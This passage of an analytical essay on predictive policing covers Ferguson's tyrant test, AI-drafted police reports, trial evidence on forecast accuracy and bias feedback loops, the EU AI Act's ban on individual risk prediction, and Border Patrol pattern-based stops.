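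These proposals are much stricter than the 2017 article. Ferguson then thought that careful implementation could reduce the risks, and he attached no consequence to a bad answer to his nine questions. Under the tyrant test, police could not use a system until its supporters had shown that the safeguards were in place. In 2021 he wrote that "rules without remedies offer only paper promises", which is a fair criticism of the nine questions.

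He had also become stricter about bias. In 2017 he accepted that a forecast map might be no more biased than officers working without one. By 2021 he was writing, about PredPol, that if a technology does not improve racially unequal policing, "that is reason enough not to use it". He still rejected a general ban and thought some tools were worth having, but he acknowledged that his safeguards would slow police innovation and that opponents of a tool would use every stage of the process to obstruct it.

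### Would a burglary map pass?

Ferguson never works through what the test would mean for the crime forecasts he had spent a decade studying. At one point he says police should need probable cause "to justify police use of any technology". A burglary map forecasts a crime that has not happened and identifies no suspect, so no judge could find probable cause for it. Nor could a judge find it for a list of people who might shoot someone next year, so the test, read literally, bans both.

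Elsewhere Ferguson asks for a warrant in "many use cases involving individualized suspicion", which would presumably exclude a burglary map. He also names predictive policing as an example of a technology that would need authorizing legislation, which would make little sense if no forecast could ever pass. On this more likely reading, a burglary map would need a statute, a check for racial bias and the consent of local residents. Detectives would probably need a warrant to use a list of people to investigate someone on it. A legislator drafting the law would have to choose between the two readings, because the stricter one would abolish the predictive policing industry.

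The local panel suits maps better than lists, because a city can easily leave one neighbourhood off a map. A list ranks people across the whole city, so a resident whose neighbourhood has refused it could still meet an officer a mile away who has seen his score.

Records that police have already collected pose a more serious problem. Camera networks and licence-plate readers record everyone who passes, whether or not police suspect them of anything. Ferguson would let this collection continue but require a warrant to search the recordings. This might restrain an ordinary police department, but a tyrant who already had the recordings could ignore or repeal the warrant rule. Lawmakers who took the assumption of a tyrant literally would have to prevent the recordings from being made at all, but Ferguson's off-limits category mainly covers private papers and the home.

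### Reports written with AI

In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) turned to software that uses a large language model to draft police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The officer fills in a few missing facts, edits the draft and submits it as the official account.

That account is often the only official record of what happened. Prosecutors and judges use it to decide on charges, whether to hold someone before trial and whether a search was legal. It matters most in minor cases, where there may be little further investigation. Ferguson worries about transcription errors, facts the model invents and how it fills gaps in the story.

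Stops pose a particular difficulty because an officer can justify one only with facts the officer knew at the time. If a language model writes the first draft of the report, it may add a plausible detail or pick out something on the recording that the officer had not noticed. The officer may then sincerely remember it as the reason for the stop. The finished report also goes into the police database, where it becomes the kind of small data that Logan and Ferguson worried about in 2016.

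HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness* describes a case in which an immigration agent gave ChatGPT one sentence and several images and asked for a "professional narrative" of an encounter where agents had used force. A federal judge noted in a 223-page ruling that reports produced with ChatGPT did not match the body-camera footage. It is also unclear whether AI report-writing tools save time. The ACLU cites an early study that found they did not, and says recent work by criminologists has added to the doubts.

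Two states had passed laws on AI-written police reports by the end of 2025. Ferguson explained in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that Utah was the first to require a notice that AI had helped to draft a report, and California was the second. With a notice, a defence lawyer at least knows to compare the report with the recording.

At a minimum, Ferguson wants more states to pass laws like these and police departments to follow the practices that the technology companies recommend. He adds that even this may not be enough unless courts, legal experts and defence lawyers examine the tools critically. His request is modest compared with his tyrant test. It includes no advance approval or right to sue, and it relies partly on advice from the companies that sell the tools. Perhaps he was asking for what he thought legislatures might pass.

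### Data that outlasts the law

In *Your Data Will Be Used Against You* (2026), Ferguson turned to the records people create about themselves with phones, cars, doorbells and search engines. Back in America, a podcast that interviewed him about the book, describes detectives taking data from a suspect's pacemaker and finding that it contradicted his story. The last part of the book considers what courts, legislatures and individuals can do, and ends with the tyrant test, under which lawmakers would design privacy protections on the assumption that the worst possible leader will be in charge.

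By then, interviewers were connecting the test to the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *How to Apply the Tyrant Test to Technology* introduced an interview with Ferguson by reporting that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had added 24 new AI applications, including tools for processing tips, reviewing social media and phone data, and confirming identities by facial recognition.

The Back in America interview also covered changes in the definition of a crime after data have been collected. Someone may search for something that is legal today, and the record of that search will still exist if a legislature makes it a crime next year. This is a better argument for the tyrant test than the colonial history because it depends only on an ordinary change in the law. It also supports collecting less data, since a warrant requirement would not protect the person once the search had become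 evidence of a crime.

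## Adopt, regulate or ban: the rival positions and the evidence

Ferguson would let police use forecasting software once they had met his conditions. Some developers, criminologists and police chiefs think police should use it now and fix problems as they find them. Activist groups such as Hamid Khan's Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles want it abolished.

### The case for adoption

Supporters start from the fact that most crime happens in a few places. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes predictive policing at its most disciplined as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, in which police concentrate patrols on those places (*What Works in American Policing Part 6*, 2026). *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of hot-spot programmes reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder.

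Police also have to decide where to patrol. Without software, a sergeant or an analyst will choose the streets, probably from the same records, and may never write the prediction down. Anyone with the crime figures can check a program's forecasts, and its makers can change a formula more easily than a sergeant can change his instincts. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of PredPol's model in which the company's co-founder Mohler penalized racially unequal predictions, with some loss of accuracy.

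Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, ask whether police would be "negligent" if they had accurate forecasts and ignored them for fear of possible bias. But they are optimistic only about maps drawn from crimes that victims report. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a program uses arrests, personal information or offences that officers can choose to overlook. On that reading, even the developers' argument for maps gives little support to a heat list.

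### The case for a ban

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) begins with Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man from Chicago's South Side. In late 2013 a police commander came to his home and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel was on the heat list, although he had no violent record and no recent contact with police.

Lum and Isaac do not call for a ban, but the case for one rests on their argument about police records. They say a program trained on these records is "predicting future policing, not future crime", because the records depend on where officers patrolled and who was willing to call them.

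Auditors usually test a forecast against the same police records used to make it. If those records over-represent certain streets, a program that reproduces the error will score well, and the department can show the council a clean audit. Khan's objection that regulation makes surveillance respectable is strongest here.

The argument's strength depends on the crime. It is very strong for drug possession, which police mostly find by looking for it, weaker for burglary, and weakest for murder, since police learn of most killings wherever they happen. A ban would also leave the records in place for sergeants to use. Lum and Isaac accept that human analysts have often produced unequal policing from the same data. They answer that people could at least expect a police chief to justify the decision, whereas software lets the chief point to a computer instead.

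### Do the tools work, and compared with what?

The Philadelphia trial ran in 2015 and 2016. The forecasting software HunchLab picked three 500-foot boxes in each police district for an eight-hour shift. Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly divided 20 districts into four groups of five. In three groups, officers heard about the boxes at roll call. One of those groups also sent a marked car to patrol the boxes, and another sent an unmarked car. The fourth group, the control group, had no access to the software. The trial covered property crime for three months and then, after the districts were randomly assigned again, violent crime for another three. The researchers compared crime in and immediately around the boxes with crime in the control districts.

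| What police did | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Told officers about the boxes | +11% | +56% |
| Also sent an unmarked car | +13% | +4% |
| Also sent a marked car | −31% | +24% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For the marked cars, the plausible range ran from 73% less property crime to 78% more.

Areas this small have little crime to prevent. The five control districts recorded 68 property crimes in and around their boxes over the 90 days. If a marked car really prevents 31% of them, five cars working eight hours a day for three months would prevent about 21 crimes.

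The forecasts were reasonable. In the control districts, the boxes and their surroundings made up about 7% of the area and had 14% of the property crime, even though the software had to pick boxes in quiet districts and shuffle them slightly so that officers would not get bored. But the trial had no group in which a marked car went to places an analyst had chosen, so it cannot show whether the software added anything to the effect of the car. The cheapest way to use the software, telling officers about the boxes and leaving the rest to them, showed no benefit.

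Plainfield, New Jersey, offers a cleaner test of accuracy because its police bought PredPol's software but, officials say, hardly ever used it to direct patrols. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with crime reports. It left out the few boxes that officers had visited, so deterrence cannot explain the incorrect forecasts. It counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the box during the shift.

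Of the robbery and assault forecasts, 0.6% were correct, as were 0.1% of those for burglary. The headline of the accompanying article, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), was based on figures like these. But there were 80 forecasts a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day, so nearly all of them had to be wrong. It would be more useful to compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of boxes placed at random, which The Markup did not calculate.

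Plainfield covers about six square miles, and on average about ten robbery and assault boxes were active at any moment, covering some 2% of the city. By a rough estimate, randomly placed boxes would have contained about 3 of the 139 robberies and assaults. The software's boxes contained 20. For burglary, random boxes would have contained about 4 of 116 and the software's contained 8, a difference that could be due to chance. So the software did much better on violence than The Markup's comparison with "blindly throwing darts at a map" suggests. But anyone who knows Plainfield could also do better than random boxes. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which dropped the software, wrote in a thesis that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's.

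Semsar and colleagues tested PredPol's published method against a stronger baseline, ordinary hot-spot maps, in a simulation of 300 days in Baltimore. One hot-spot map used the past month's crimes and another used at least a year's. Each day the simulated police went to the places marked on a map, found some of the real crimes in the city's records, and added them to the data for the next day's map. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of eight set-ups, and the one-month map had the lowest in six. But by the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six of the eight. This fits the suspicion that some of PredPol's advantage in the Los Angeles trial came from using more data than the simple maps.

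Supporters can fairly ask how well police predict without software. In England and Wales, officers who attend a domestic abuse call fill in a questionnaire and then use their own judgement to grade the risk of serious harm. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) found that officers predicted poorly, in some cases worse than chance. The result held after the researchers adjusted for the possibility that a correct warning had prevented the violence.

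An earlier study, *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), found that 11.8% of domestic abuse calls in Greater Manchester were followed within a year by another report involving injury or a sex offence. Officers missed 88.8% of those cases, and 84.4% of the cases they graded high-risk had no such repeat. In *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024), a machine-learning model that used past calls and criminal records missed only 24% of such cases.

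The model catches more serious repeats than officers do, but it also wrongly flags more of the other cases. Grogger's overall score works out as the average of the share of serious repeats a method catches and the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Guessing scores 50%, the officers scored 51.5% and the best model 64%. A model that catches 76% of the serious repeats and scores no more than 64% must wrongly flag at least 48% of the other cases. In 1,000 calls, officers would catch 13 of the 118 serious repeats and wrongly flag 72 other cases. The model would catch about 90 and wrongly flag more than 420.

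The model is still better than the officers, but much of its advantage comes from flagging half of all calls. Flagging that many might be worthwhile if a flag brings an offer of help, and Grogger and colleagues suggest using such a model only to rank incoming calls, followed by a better questionnaire. It would be a terrible way to choose whom to investigate. The officers were also a weak comparison, because police in England get little training in making these predictions and seldom learn how they turned out. A patrol officer who hears about every burglary on her beat may do better.

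### Can anyone remove the bias?

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police happen to have recorded 51 offences in the first and 49 in the second. Each day the department sends its only patrol to the district with the higher total, and the patrol records five offences there. After ten days the totals are 101 and 49. The first district now appears to have about twice as much crime, although every record is true and no officer has treated anyone unfairly.

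Suppose residents of each district also report five offences a day. After ten days the totals are 151 and 99, so the first district has 60% of the records instead of 67%. Reports from the public slow the feedback loop, but the patrol still goes to the first district every day, and that district's share of the records keeps rising towards two-thirds.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this can happen under a less crude rule, which sends the patrol to district A or B at random in proportion to past records. Let n be the number of recorded offences in a district and λ the chance that a visit there turns up another. If only patrols produce records, the probability that the next one comes from A is

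$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

To learn crime rates, a program needs data that reflect only those rates, but police records also depend on where police have already been. Suppose a visit turns up an offence 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. A fair split would send about 48% of patrols to A and 52% to B, but the program's rule ends up sending the patrol to B every day.

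Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, the program should discard 90% of the offences that patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In a simulation with Oakland data, the busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected program eventually sent every patrol there, but with the correction the district's share settled close to 56.7%.

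This is the best evidence that engineers can reduce the bias, but the program must be given data showing which offences patrols discovered and which the public reported. Police may not record the difference, and Plainfield's crime reports did not show it. The proof also assumes that both kinds of record follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues admit that the correction may fail if people in some districts are less willing to call the police. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their real crime rate.

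Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although national survey data implied that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes found wherever the algorithm sent police, it predicted a steadily higher likelihood of crime in those places.

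The simulation shows what would happen if a city fed such records into the software. PredPol's makers designed it for burglary and car crime, and the 20% was an assumption. The survey shows where drug users live, which may not be where they buy or use drugs. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replies that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It adds that the feedback loop would appear even if the estimates were wrong.

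Brantingham and colleagues looked for bias in real arrests from the Los Angeles trial, which compared the algorithm's maps with the analysts'. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts'. Total arrests across each division were also about the same. Inside the boxes marked on the maps, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so did crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

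This suggests only that the algorithm made arrests no more racially unequal than the analysts did, and the analysts may have been biased too. The study did not count stops that ended without an arrest, though these are what a person in a box is most likely to experience. It also could not detect a feedback loop, because the maps alternated from day to day and what officers recorded while using one map could enter the data for the other.

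A larger study, The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* (2021), examined 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for dozens of police departments and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, argues that unequal forecasts are not evidence of a fault, since Black Americans are much more often victims of crime. He is right that a map showing equal risk everywhere would be useless, but checking whether the forecasts match actual crime requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police, and few cities have one.

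The Baltimore simulation makes it harder to assume that older methods are fairer. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in average police numbers in five of the eight set-ups, while the long-term hot-spot map had the largest in six. In some set-ups, White neighbourhoods had more police on average, the opposite of what critics expect. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol also amplified bias faster, so a longer run might change the ranking. They treated the crimes in police records as the true total, so their simulation could measure new bias but not bias already in the records.

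### What governments stopped, and what continued

Los Angeles and Chicago had ended particular programmes, but Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in June 2020. The company behind PredPol, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab in 2018, so police could still buy crime forecasts, but from fewer companies.

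The European Union has banned some predictions about individuals but not predictions about places. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Examples of these characteristics in the Act's preamble include where someone lives, their debts and the type of car they drive. The prohibition does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

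The prohibition does not cover a burglary map, which makes no assessment of a person, or a list of likely victims. The word "solely" also leaves room for argument about whether it covers a system like Chicago's list, which used criminal records. A police force could argue that an arrest is an objective fact, and a court would have to decide whether a past arrest is enough to exempt the system.

Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a 2025 Associated Press investigation that found the US Border Patrol was using AI to search licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flag vehicles for police to pull over. He also cites an ACLU article that lists stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin prompted by driving patterns.

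In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that the Border Patrol also had "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams", which examined people's financial activity. According to Techdirt, an agent on one team passed information about Kyle Olson to local police, who stopped him as he drove across Montana. The official reason was an obstructed licence plate. The agent wrote that he had seen financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Police charged Olson with driving under the influence. The Border Patrol defended the teams' work as a smart way to find criminals.

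These reports expose a gap in the legal debate that Ferguson began in 2012, although they do not show how often the flags are right. He asked how much a forecast should count towards reasonable suspicion. American police can stop a driver for any traffic offence they observe, whatever their real motive, so they may never need to mention the forecast to a judge. Olson learned of the forecast only because he received a Homeland Security document during his court case. A driver let go with a warning about a dirty licence plate would have no reason to ask for such a document.
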